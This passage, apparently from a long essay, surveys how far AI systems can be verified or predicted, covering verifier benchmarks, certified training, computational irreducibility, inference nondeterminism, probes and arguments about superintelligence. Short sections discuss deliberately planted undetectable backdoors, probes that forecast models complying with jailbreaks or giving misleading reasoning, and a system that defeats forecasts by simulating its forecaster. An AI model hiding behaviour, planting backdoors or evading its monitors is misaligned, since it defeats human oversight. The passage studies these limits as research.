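Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on two older benchmarks of trained image classifiers, without GPUs and with a six-minute limit. The best verifier on the first benchmark solved 47 of 90 instances, and the best on the second solved 20 of 30. In the first benchmark, 16 instances had a relative interval gap of at least 200,000, far larger than the gap for any other instance. In the second, seven instances that at most two verifiers could certify all had an effective dimension above 1,000. A large unstable fraction made little difference to the number of timeouts when the effective dimension was small. Troxell and colleagues don't claim that the five measures fully explain run times.

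They also constructed networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. In one type, the first layers map the whole input region to a single point, so the later layers always receive the same values, no matter how many layers there are. Four of the verifiers proved all five of these instances in a few seconds each. In another type, neurons come in pairs in which either neuron can switch off, but never both at once. PyRAT proved all 14 of these instances and Marabou proved only two, so the same networks can be easy for one verifier and hard for another. Because the right answers were known, related tests also exposed a bug that had made a popular verifier give false proofs.

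Networks that compute the same function can differ in difficulty. A program called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its neurons can switch. In the competition, SuperSimple solved 43% of a benchmark that included such rewritten networks, and α,β-CROWN solved all of it. Training selects weights for their outputs, and many sets of weights give the same outputs, so a trained network's difficulty may depend on details that the developer never considered.

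### From image classifiers to language models

GPU memory limits the size of network that current verifiers can handle. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used roughly 27 gigabytes on a single GPU to compute linear bounds for a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons and about a billion weights. Splitting the calculation between two GPUs halved the memory needed on each, but in deeper networks this method had to replace some linear bounds with interval bounds. As a result, the final bounds were off by about 2.5 for a network with four layers and about 750 for one with six. A second method kept the bounds exact but reduced peak memory by only 34 to 39%. During branch and bound, the numbers that tune each neuron's bounds took up more memory than the weights.

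Developers rarely publish the sizes of the strongest language models. Kimi K2, a model Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as VGG-16 and 13 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

The questions differ at least as much as the networks. An instance for VGG-16 concerns slight changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. An all-inputs question about a language model would cover every text that fits into its context. The competition's sentence classifiers come closest to language, but a language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier examines only the 4,000-parameter network that classifies them.

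Complete verification of frontier language models is far beyond current methods. This does not show that the models are hard instances in the sense of complexity theory, because a faster method may exist that nobody has found.

### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also, as Gwern suggests, train a network to be easy to verify. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to give right answers on the examples. Certified training also computes bounds on the network's outputs for all inputs in a small region around each example, and adjusts the weights to keep the answer right even for the worst output the bounds allow. Loose bounds worsen the network's training score, so training favours weights for which simple bounds are tight.

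Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained six image classifiers with a form of certified training. He then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The table shows four of the networks. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proved that no permitted pixel change alters the answer. A change of 2/255 means up to two of the 255 brightness steps.

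| Task and permitted change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Good ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right. Networks with certified protection against changes of two brightness steps score at least ten percentage points lower, and those protected against eight steps score nearly forty points lower. Part of the gap comes from differences in the networks' designs, but certified training usually lowers accuracy even when the design is the same.

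The wide network for 2/255 is more accurate than the standard one but harder to verify. Its share of robust, correctly classified images could be between 60.28% and 74.61%, depending on how many of the images whose verification timed out are robust. The networks for 8/255 had the fewest timeouts, presumably because training had pushed them hardest towards simple behaviour.

Across all six networks, α,β-CROWN settled 95% of the 60,000 runs, and the other 2,994 (5%) timed out. For the 2026 competition, Kaulen drew 60 instances from the 60,000 runs and deliberately favoured difficult ones, including 36 that had taken more than 100 seconds or timed out. The best verifier solved 38 of the 60 (63%). This figure alone would make networks with certified training seem harder to verify than they were across the full set.

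All six are small image classifiers. The downsides of training a large language model the same way are unknown, and developers would first have to decide which region around a text the guarantee should cover.

### Could training hide behaviour by accident?

Good results on typical networks don't protect against someone who deliberately builds an undetectable backdoor into a network, as in the result of Goldwasser and colleagues. Gwern gives a similar example from sorting. Quicksort is usually fast, but an attacker who chooses its input can make it very slow.

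Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce such networks by accident. Training improves the weights in small steps, each guided by slightly better results on the examples. A cryptographic function offers hardly any such guidance, because a key that is nearly right usually works no better than one that is completely wrong. This argument is informal, and nobody has proved that training cannot produce such a network. The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly. Networks without cryptography can also be too hard for today's verifiers, as with the unsolved instances on small transformers.

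A proof that trained networks are usually easy, or usually hard, to verify would be a result about average-case complexity, which requires a distribution of instances. Training provides a distribution of networks, since the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. But that distribution depends on the data, the design and the training procedure, and nobody can yet describe it precisely enough to prove such a result. The distribution would also have to include the questions asked about each network, because the same network may be easy to verify for tiny changes to an image and hard for larger ones. Experiments alone cannot settle the matter, because a short proof may exist even when a verifier times out.

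## Can behaviour be predicted faster than by running the system?

Someone playing against a chess program can find out its next move by running a copy of the program, but if the program computes for ten minutes, the copy takes ten minutes too. The question is whether some other calculation can give the move for that single known position sooner.

In the mid-1980s, after experiments with cellular automata, Wolfram proposed that many systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that no calculation can predict their behaviour faster than running them. Cellular automata are still the standard test case.

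### Rows of black and white cells

An elementary cellular automaton consists of a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and a rule that produces the next row. A cell's new colour depends only on its own old colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbered them from 0 to 255.

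Under Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. Starting from a single black cell, the rows are:

| Row | Cells |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 |
| 2 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 100000001 |

With this starting row, every row whose number is a power of 2 has black cells only at its two ends. Computing row 1,024 step by step takes about a million updates, but anyone who knows the pattern can write the row down directly.

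Nobody knows a comparable pattern for Rule 30 or Rule 110. Rule 110 turns a cell white if the cell and its two neighbours were all black, all white, or black only on the left, and black otherwise. Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is universal, meaning it can carry out any computation given a suitable starting row.

### A definition of irreducibility

Wolfram's claim is hard to test as stated. If "no shortcut" means that every method must compute exactly the same rows, a program that computes slightly different rows and corrects the last one would technically count as a shortcut. We also can't define irreducibility by how complicated a single row is. In a system whose states are 0 or 1, each state is trivial to print, even if it is hard to predict which one comes next.

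Zwirn and Delahaye therefore define irreducibility for a whole sequence f(1), f(2), f(3), ... The sequence is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n produces, on its way to f(n), data from which a second program can quickly extract all the earlier values in order. "Quickly" means in far less time than the best step-by-step method needs for an average step.

They then prove that if the sequence is irreducible, no program can compute f(n) substantially faster than the best step-by-step method. Suppose a substantially faster program existed. By the definition of irreducibility, it would produce data for all the earlier values. We could pause it each time it did so, extract the value and continue, which would add very little time. This would give us a step-by-step method faster than the best one, which is impossible.

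The definition is precise, but Zwirn and Delahaye leave it as an open problem to prove that any explicit sequence satisfies it. They list six candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, n! and 2ⁿ written in decimal. At least two of these fail. To get 2¹⁰⁰⁰ we don't need a thousand doublings, because nine squarings and five doublings are enough:

2 → 2³ → 2⁷ → 2¹⁵ → 2³¹ → 2⁶² → 2¹²⁵ → 2²⁵⁰ → 2⁵⁰⁰ → 2¹⁰⁰⁰

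Each arrow is a squaring, followed by a doubling if the new exponent is odd. Writing out every power up to 2ⁿ takes time proportional to n², because the numbers get longer. With a fast multiplication method, the time for repeated squaring grows only slightly faster than in proportion to n. A program can also compute n! much faster by multiplying numbers of similar length together than by listing all the earlier factorials.

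### What is proved

The time hierarchy theorem implies that some computations cannot be sped up much. For example, some yes-or-no problems can be solved in about n² log² n steps but not in n² steps, where n is the length of the input.

The proof resembles the one for the halting problem, with a time limit added. Leaving aside some details about constants, it works like this:

1. Write a program D that takes the text of a program p, of length n, and runs p on its own text for n² steps.
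2. If p gives an answer in that time, D gives the opposite answer. Running p costs D slightly more than n² steps, because simulating another program has some overhead.
3. Suppose a faster program F always gave the same answers as D within n² steps.
4. When D receives F's own text, it runs F to the end and gives the opposite answer. So F and D disagree on this input, and F cannot exist.

Zwirn and Delahaye conclude that no method can predict the result of every program on every input more than about log² n times faster than running the program.

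This theorem is the firmest result behind the idea of irreducibility, and it doesn't depend on P differing from NP. It shows that every fast forecasting method gets some program wrong, but not whether a particular chess program is one of those. It also ignores constant factors, since a Turing machine can always be replaced by one that runs ten times as fast by handling several symbols at once. An opponent who wants to know the chess program's move after one minute instead of ten needs only a constant-factor speedup, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

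### What is conjectured

For Rule 110, the best evidence concerns parallel computing. A single processor has to make about t² updates to find the colour of one cell after t steps. With one processor for each cell, this takes t rounds. *Lattice Gas Prediction is P-complete* explains that a real shortcut would need only about log t rounds, or a fixed power of log t, with a polynomial number of processors. For a million steps, that might be 20 rounds, or 400 if the power is two.

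The class NC contains the problems that can be sped up this much. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P translates into it by a very simple procedure. If one P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, as *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) notes. Predicting Rule 110 therefore can't be sped up this much unless NC equals P. Specialists believe the two classes differ, according to *Nontrivial Turmites are Turing-universal* (2017), but nobody has proved it.

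*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) omits this condition and infers from Rule 110's universality that computing a later row requires simulating each step "without shortcuts". *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld) also treats the rule's universality as proof that it is irreducible.

A system can be universal and still be predictable faster than by running it. For example, a universal machine can be slowed down so that it does one step of real work at times 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and only counts in between. It is still universal, and no algorithm can decide for every input whether it will ever halt. Yet its state after a million steps depends on just 20 steps of real work, so a predictor can find it almost at once. *Book Review*, a review of Wolfram's *A New Kind of Science*, makes the related point that proving that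 questions about Rule 110 are hard requires showing that the rule simulates Turing machines efficiently.

Even when predicting a system is P-complete, it may be possible to predict it much faster than by running it. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* constructs automata that take nᵏ steps to simulate n steps of a Turing machine, and predicting them can still be P-complete. With k = 2, a million steps of the automaton simulate only a thousand steps of the Turing machine.

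### A shortcut for those who know the factors

Start with 2 and repeatedly square it, keeping only the remainder after division by 77. The third squaring, for example, gives 16² = 256, which leaves 25. Ten steps give

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16.

After ten squarings, the number is 2 to the power 2¹⁰, or 2¹⁰²⁴, reduced modulo 77. Anyone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find it faster. By Euler's theorem, 2⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, where 60 = (7 − 1) × (11 − 1). We can therefore subtract multiples of 60 from the exponent. Since 1,024 = 17 × 60 + 4, the answer is 2⁴ = 16.

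With such a small modulus, we could also notice that the numbers repeat every four steps. With a modulus of several hundred digits, the repetition takes far too long to appear, and no known practical method can find the factors. Ron Rivest used this difficulty in a puzzle he published in 1999, which required about 80 trillion squarings modulo a 616-digit number. He had chosen the factors himself, so he could compute the answer with a few thousand multiplications. Bernard Fabrot, who didn't know them, finished the squarings in 2019 after about three and a half years of computing.

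The person who knew the factors could thus predict the result quickly, while everyone else could only do so slowly. Nobody has proved that people without the factors have to do every squaring. No faster method is known for them, but that doesn't prove the process is irreducible.

### Trying to outrun small machines

Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, looked for shortcuts systematically. They ran all 2,985,984 Turing machines with three states and two symbols (under their conventions) on 21 inputs each, and stopped any run that had not finished after 1,000 steps. They then used a program that guesses formulas for number sequences to predict the results of the unfinished runs from the finished ones. A prediction was a complete success only if the output, the running time and the amount of tape used were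 correct for every input.

Removing duplicates and machines with nothing interesting to predict left 1,684 cases. On the second attempt, the program failed to complete only eight (0.47%) and made no wrong predictions. The longest run among the eight took 894,481,409 steps. In a sample of four-state machines, the program failed on 69 of 30,955 (0.2%), giving wrong answers for 40 of those. For one of the 40, it predicted 45,925 steps, but the machine took 43,739.

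Very small machines mostly do simple things, so these percentages tell us little about larger programs. The failures are more instructive. Zenil and colleagues give the first eleven outputs of one machine for which the program found no formula, beginning 21, 43, 1367, 2735, 1398111, and blame the rapid growth. But the machine writes in binary, and there the outputs look quite different:

| Output | In binary, split in two |
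|---|---|
| 21 | 1010 1 |
| 43 | 1010 11 |
| 1367 | 10101010 111 |
| 2735 | 10101010 1111 |
| 1398111 | 1010101010101010 11111 |

Each output ends with one more 1 than the previous output, and the alternating block before these 1s doubles in length after every second output. All eleven outputs fit this pattern, which provides a shortcut that the guessing program did not find, although they don't prove that the pattern continues forever. Zenil and colleagues themselves warn that converting binary outputs to decimal can hide simple patterns.

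### Predicting less than everything

A forecast doesn't have to give the colour of every cell. Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for exact rules that describe only the larger features of an automaton, and found them for most of the 256 elementary rules. Their method has four steps:

1. Group the cells into blocks of a fixed length N.
2. Choose a summary that gives each possible block a symbol, with at least two different blocks sharing one.
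3. Look for a new automaton that works on these symbols alone, with one of its steps standing for N steps of the old one.
4. Accept it only if the two routes always agree: running the old automaton and then summarising must give the same result as summarising first and then running the new one.

Rule 146 produces patterns that look random. But if its cells are grouped into blocks of three, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks change every three steps according to Rule 128, under which a block stays black only if it and both its neighbours were black. This works because Rule 146 can produce three black cells in a row only from five black cells in a row, so solid black areas shrink from both ends. If five neighbouring blocks are black and the blocks on either side are not, Rule 128 predicts that three black blocks will be left after three steps of Rule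 146, one after six and none after nine. It doesn't predict the irregular pattern around them.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found such summaries for 240 of the 256 rules. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their variants, such as mirror images. They did not know whether these rules have no summary or whether their search, which covered only short blocks, was too small. They later argued in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* that the chance of finding a summary approaches certainty as the blocks get longer.

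However, coarse-grained prediction is useful only if the summary includes what we want to know. One of their summaries for Rule 110 records only whether a block reads 01010, which the rule never produces after the starting row. The forecast that this block won't appear again is always right, but they call it trivial.

### Networks and their copies

A forward pass has a fixed cost, but this doesn't make it irreducible. A developer can train a smaller network to imitate a large one, and it will often give the same answer at a fraction of the cost. (Whether it does so on a given input is uncertain until someone runs the large one.)

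Long chains of generated reasoning are a better candidate for behaviour that can't be predicted faster than by running the model, because the model needs each token before it can compute the next. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* argues that some problems require sequential work that more processors can't replace. But a long chain doesn't show that the problem needed one, since a model may spend thousands of tokens on arithmetic that a calculator does almost instantly.

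Companies that run language models use a modest shortcut called speculative decoding. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single pass, because it can process tokens in parallel once they are given. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects. If it always picks its most likely token, the final text is the same as it would have written alone, apart from rounding effects. The method often makes generation two or three times as fast.

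A full copy of the model saves no computation, but it can still provide the answer in advance if it starts earlier or runs on faster hardware. (The undecidability of some iterated networks doesn't matter here, because the number of steps is limited.)

### When a copy gives a different answer

A copy can diverge from the original because of random sampling, numerical differences or different inputs. Sampling is a problem only if the copy can't use the same random draws.

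Numerical differences are less obvious. Computers round after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traced most of the variation in language models' answers to something other than the cause many engineers had assumed, which was that the parallel parts of a graphics processor finish in an unpredictable order. Multiplying the same two tables of numbers a thousand times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result every time.

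The same prompt can get different replies mainly because servers process requests from several users together in batches, and the software splits up its sums differently for batches of different sizes. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines sent the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a model 1,000 times, always picking the most likely token, and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

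After the engineers rewrote the calculations so that the order of the sums no longer depended on the batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. Their improved version took 42 seconds on a speed test that the usual software finished in 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, adopted the method.

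Small differences can matter more in long chains of reasoning. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of processors and the batch size altered one small reasoning model's accuracy by up to 9% and the length of its responses by up to 9,000 tokens. These effects make a copy less reliable because the forecaster lacks information about the server, not because the computation is irreducible. Developers can remove the problem by accepting slower inference.

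Unknown future inputs are harder to deal with. An agent's next action may depend on a web page that doesn't exist yet. If small differences in the input also tend to grow, even a good guess about that page may not help for long. This is sensitive dependence, the defining feature of chaos. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the standard formula for how long a forecast of a chaotic system remains useful:

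T = (1/λ) · log(δ/(Cε))

Here ε is the initial error, δ is the largest acceptable error, λ is the rate at which errors grow and C is a constant of the system. Suppose errors double at every step, C is 1, the initial error is a millionth and the largest acceptable error is 0.1. The forecast then lasts about 17 steps. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely adds only about ten steps.

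Chaos and irreducibility are separate obstacles. The rule that replaces x with 4x(1 − x) is chaotic, and errors double at each step on average. But if x₀ = sin²(θ), the exact value after n steps is sin²(2ⁿθ), a formula that skips the steps in between. A copy of a chaotic program that has the same inputs and rounds in the same way has no initial error for the chaos to amplify.

The formula also fits language models poorly, because tokens are discrete. A small numerical error usually has no effect on the text, since the most likely token stays the same. When two tokens are almost tied, the error can change which one is chosen, and the replies may then diverge completely. Thinking Machines' replies, for example, were identical for the first 102 tokens and then diverged.

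### Reading the result early

Researchers may be able to use a network's intermediate numbers to predict how a reply will turn out long before it ends. They test this with small classifiers called probes. They record the numbers during many runs, label each run with its result, and train the probe to predict the label from the numbers.

*Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) used probes to predict a model's behaviour from the numbers it computes while reading its prompt. On 27 text classification datasets, stopping early when the probe could already supply the answer made step-by-step reasoning 65% faster with little loss of accuracy. Probes also predicted early when a model would refuse a question, comply with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round its safety training) or ignore the required format. They did worse on longer outputs and on tasks that required knowledge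 the model lacked.

Other work follows the chain of reasoning as the model writes it. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trains a separate probe for each of several layers and combines their results into a running forecast of the final output. The aim is to predict what a model will do even if its written reasoning is misleading. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) cites a study by Boppana and colleagues in which probes identified the final answer well before it appeared in the text.

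*Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* trains a forecaster to estimate, from a single run of a model, how often the model would give the same answer if it tried again and whether a change to the input would alter the answer. Measuring these directly takes dozens to hundreds of new runs for each input. The researchers do these runs once, to produce the forecaster's training examples.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) used probes to test whether models plan far ahead, with inconclusive results. It warns that a powerful probe may memorise quirks of its training data or do calculations of its own, so a good score doesn't prove that the model had already computed its answer. This matters less for prediction, because a probe that does some of the calculation itself is still useful if it is fast and accurate on new inputs, though one that has memorised quirks will fail on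 those inputs.

Probes predict a summary of the reply, such as its answer or whether it is a refusal, but not its exact wording. In this they resemble the block summaries of Israeli and Goldenfeld, though they come without a guarantee. The theory of irreducibility does not rule out such forecasts, and they seem to work best where the result depends least on the later steps.

### From irreducibility to agency

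Two papers from 2025 try to derive more from these limits. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, claims to prove that every truly autonomous system is unpredictable from outside. The argument goes from autonomy to universality, then to undecidability, and then to irreducibility, and there is a problem at each step.

Azadi calls an agent autonomous if its internal state depends on more than its current input, its actions come partly from that state, and it can both sense and change its environment. Azadi then constructs an agent that meets these conditions and uses the environment as the tape of a universal Turing machine. This proves that some autonomous agents are universal, but Azadi claims that all of them are. A heating controller that keeps the heating on for at least ten minutes once it starts meets all three conditions, and it can't run arbitrary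 programs. Azadi's theorem also requires the agent to be able to achieve arbitrary goals, but if these include running any given program, the theorem assumes what the proof is meant to establish.

The inference from undecidability to irreducibility assumes that there are individual starting states for which a yes-or-no question about the future is undecidable. There are no such states, because for any single state, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. The slowed-down universal machine is a counterexample to the inference itself, since its long-term behaviour is undecidable but its state at any given time is easy to compute.

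Azadi's definition of irreducibility fails too. It requires that, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that computes the output from the input be at least about as long as the process's running time. But the process is itself such a program, so if its text is 1,000 bits long, the shortest program can't be much longer than that, even if the process runs for a billion steps. Only processes whose running time stays below a fixed limit on almost all inputs can satisfy the definition, which is the opposite of what Azadi intended.

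The same mistake affects the claim that irreducible systems constantly generate new information. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2018), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, show that a description of a deterministic system's state at time t needs only the system's rule, its starting state and the number t. Writing t = 1,000,000 takes about 20 bits. The same three items are enough to reconstruct the whole history up to that point, so Azadi is wrong to state that the length of the history's shortest description grows in proportion to time.

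Ganguly makes a narrower claim, that no agent can compute in every chaotic environment how far ahead its own predictions remain accurate. In a proof sketch, Ganguly relates this to the halting problem but does not show how to turn a question about halting into one about forecasts. Ganguly's own assumptions also suggest that a program could compute this if it knew the environment's exact rule. If errors must grow until they exceed the acceptable limit, the program can compare the forecast with increasingly precise simulations and will always eventually find a failure. Ganguly suggests that language models drift in long chains of reasoning for similar reasons, but describes this as an illustration rather than an empirical finding.

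Azadi doesn't apply the theorem to AI and, citing an argument by Johannes Jaeger, denies that any AI system can have genuine agency. But the three conditions don't exclude AI. An AI agent that saves notes, chooses its actions partly based on those notes and changes files on a computer meets all three as easily as the heating controller does.

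## Does a more intelligent system escape prediction?

Another argument for unpredictability depends on how intelligent a system is, not on how long it computes. In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy claims to prove that even someone who knows a superintelligence's goals cannot "precisely and consistently" predict what it will do to achieve them.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The proof is by contradiction:

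1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
3. The person is therefore as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

Step 1 is the assumption that the person always predicts correctly, so the contradiction rules out only perfect prediction. Yampolskiy accepts this and concedes that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance. He adds that their accuracy has a limit, but the proof doesn't establish one. Brcic and Yampolskiy later noted that the proof also relies on an unstated definition of superhuman intelligence.

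Step 3 doesn't account for tools. A club player who secretly follows a chess program on a phone makes the program's moves without having its skill. Similarly, someone who predicts a superintelligence by running a copy of it does not become superintelligent. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia about AI safety, has a more careful version of the argument. It claims only that the programmers of a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves "without machine aid".

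In principle, a person could run the network with pencil and paper. At one multiplication a second, one forward pass through a network with a trillion weights would take about 32,000 years, but the proof sets no time limit. If doing this arithmetic makes the person as intelligent as the network, no network can be more intelligent than every possible person. If it doesn't, step 3 is wrong. The argument is much more convincing with a time limit and a ban on tools, but it is then about unaided human thought.

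Step 2 also requires predicting the complete decision. If a chess program chooses only from a list of legal moves, its programmers can be certain that it will never make an illegal one, but knowing this doesn't help them play well. The proof therefore doesn't support Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes 100% safe AI impossible. For example, the filter on the medical network guarantees that no patient under 18 gets a yes, without anyone having to predict the network's other answers.

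### Checking an answer without being able to find it

A forecaster may be able to recognise a good answer without being able to find one, an idea that the complexity class NP formalises. Suppose a system receives satisfiable formulas with 300 variables and 1,200 clauses, and a filter passes on only assignments that satisfy them. A person can check such an assignment by hand in a few hours. We can predict that every assignment we receive will be correct, although we may not be able to predict which one it will be.

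If P differs from NP, no polynomial-time algorithm finds a satisfying assignment for every satisfiable formula. A forecaster limited to polynomial time will therefore fail on some of these formulas, though it can check any assignment it is given.

Sometimes a forecaster can even predict a system's exact answer without being able to find it unaided. Like Rivest with his puzzle, someone who multiplies two 300-digit primes and asks a superintelligence to factorise the product knows the right reply in advance, but couldn't have worked it out from the product alone.

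The gap between checking an answer and finding one helps a forecaster most when there are very many candidates and a quick test for each. Choosing a chess move usually meets neither condition. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a player who could reliably recognise the best one could find it by considering each in turn. There is also usually no short proof that a move wins, because the proof must include an answer to every reply, and to every reply after that. A superintelligence's plan for a country's economy would have many alternatives, but nobody has a quick test for whether such a plan is good.

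### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In chess we can often predict the result even when we can't predict or evaluate the moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in a 1997 match. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves by intuition, but they knew it would try to win. Vingean uncertainty is this combination of less confidence about a system's actions and more confidence about their outcome.

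An amateur playing Deep Blue can be almost certain of losing, even without being able to predict its sequence of moves. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and an amateur who knows nothing about Deep Blue's style can give each a probability of 5%. If there were 20 options at every turn, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row would be about 1 in 10⁵².

Arbital compares Deep Blue with RandomBlue, an imaginary player that picks each move at random using the probabilities a forecaster gave to Deep Blue's possible moves. Suppose the forecaster knows enough chess to give some moves higher probabilities than others.

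| Forecast | Deep Blue | RandomBlue |
|---|---|---|
| Next move | the forecaster's probabilities | the same probabilities |
| Likely winner against a good amateur | Deep Blue | the amateur |
| What a surprising move suggests | the amateur is in more trouble than expected | RandomBlue has probably blundered |

The forecasts for the next move are identical, but the forecasts for the game differ because the forecaster knows how Deep Blue chooses its moves. If Deep Blue plays an odd-looking move, its search has probably found something that the amateur missed. With unlimited computing power, the forecaster could work out Deep Blue's moves and would not need this indirect reasoning.

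Vingean uncertainty disappears when the task is simple enough. People already know how to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence can't surprise them with a better strategy. When the forecaster knows the right answer, greater ability makes a system easier to predict. A superintelligence that is trying to answer correctly will say that 7 × 8 is 56, while a child who is still learning the tables might say almost anything. This is an exception to Yampolskiy's suggested rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the system and the forecaster.

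### Replies to Vinge

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made a much stronger claim in his 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*. He said that writers who tried to imagine the future in detail "felt an opaque wall" between them and the unknowable.

Yampolskiy quotes two replies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that the future would be unpredictable. He expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, and thought that economic theory could predict some of the behaviour of competing superintelligences. He also argued that people could forecast much of the outcome from the values of whoever built the first superintelligence, because it would have the power to reshape the world to fit those values.

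The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that forecasts could become much less reliable and still be useful. At the very least, the laws of physics would exclude some possibilities. Complexity theory also excludes some. For example, even a superintelligence won't have a polynomial-time algorithm for NEXP-complete problems, because none exists.

Nielsen's exclusions hold whatever a superintelligence wants, but they leave open a huge range of possible futures. Bostrom's forecasts are more informative but need more assumptions. His forecast that a superintelligence will expand into space assumes it has a goal for which more space or matter is useful, and his forecast based on its builders' values assumes they succeed in giving it those values.

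The economist Robin Hanson argued that a mind with human understanding could grasp more advanced minds at least in general terms. In his 1998 reply to critics, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still leaned intuitively towards the strong claim, but he put more weight on a milder one, that progress after superintelligence would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier progress.

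### When nobody knows the goal

Forecasting the result of a chess game requires knowing the program's goal. Suppose a strong program is trying either to win or to lose, and we think the two are equally likely. We can infer from its skill that a draw is unlikely, but not which side will win.

Some forecasts remain possible because many different goals call for the same intermediate steps, an idea Arbital terms instrumental convergence. A chess program designed to win and one designed to make the game last as long as possible will both avoid being checkmated early. Arbital gives the example of an alien machine with superconducting cables. We could recognise the cables as an efficient way to transmit electricity without knowing what the electricity was for.

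Past behaviour can also suggest a goal. If a program has won its last thousand games, we can expect it to win the next one. However, Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that behaviour alone isn't enough to identify an agent's goal, even if we always prefer the simplest explanation. For example, a program that loses every game could be a bad player whose goal is to win or a good player whose goal is to lose.

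This ambiguity doesn't matter as long as both explanations predict the same moves, but it does if the developers make the program better at achieving its goal. A program whose goal is to win will then start winning, while one whose goal is to lose will lose even faster.

### A system that defies its forecast

Suppose a system has to turn left or right, and it reads a public forecast of its choice and does the opposite. Then no public forecast of that choice can be correct.

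A private forecast can be correct even when a system defies the announced one. If a system always does the opposite of the forecast it is given, a forecaster can announce "left" and write "right" on a piece of paper the system doesn't see. Defying a forecast doesn't require intelligence, since a program can do it with one line of code.

A system that tries to defy private forecasts must first work out what they are, and intelligence helps with that. The program q in the halting proof does this by running the forecasting algorithm H on q's own text. Brcic and Yampolskiy cite a similar result in economics, that no computer can perfectly forecast an economy whose participants know the computer's forecasting program. In practice, a system also needs enough time to run the forecasting program before acting. If the forecaster runs a copy of the system until the copy decides, the system can't work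 out the forecast the same way, because it would have to finish a complete run of itself before making its own decision.

Some games also reward unpredictability. A good program for rock-paper-scissors chooses each option at random with a probability of one third, so an opponent who can't see the random draws will guess right only a third of the time. But the opponent can still predict that about 1,000 of the next 3,000 choices will be rock.

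### Public forecasts that come true

A public forecast can be correct even if it changes what people do. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls from the same year, showed when this is possible. *Performative Prediction* (2023) explains that we can write the outcome as a function R of the forecast and look for a forecast P with R(P) = P. Such a forecast exists if R is continuous, meaning it has no jumps, and its values stay within the range of possible forecasts.

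Suppose a candidate receives 72 − 0.2P per cent of the vote when a forecast of P per cent is published. The correct published forecast is 60 per cent, since 72 − 0.2 × 60 = 60. If the candidate would have received 64 per cent without a published forecast, 64 per cent is the correct private forecast. Publishing it would make it wrong, because the candidate would then receive 59.2 per cent.

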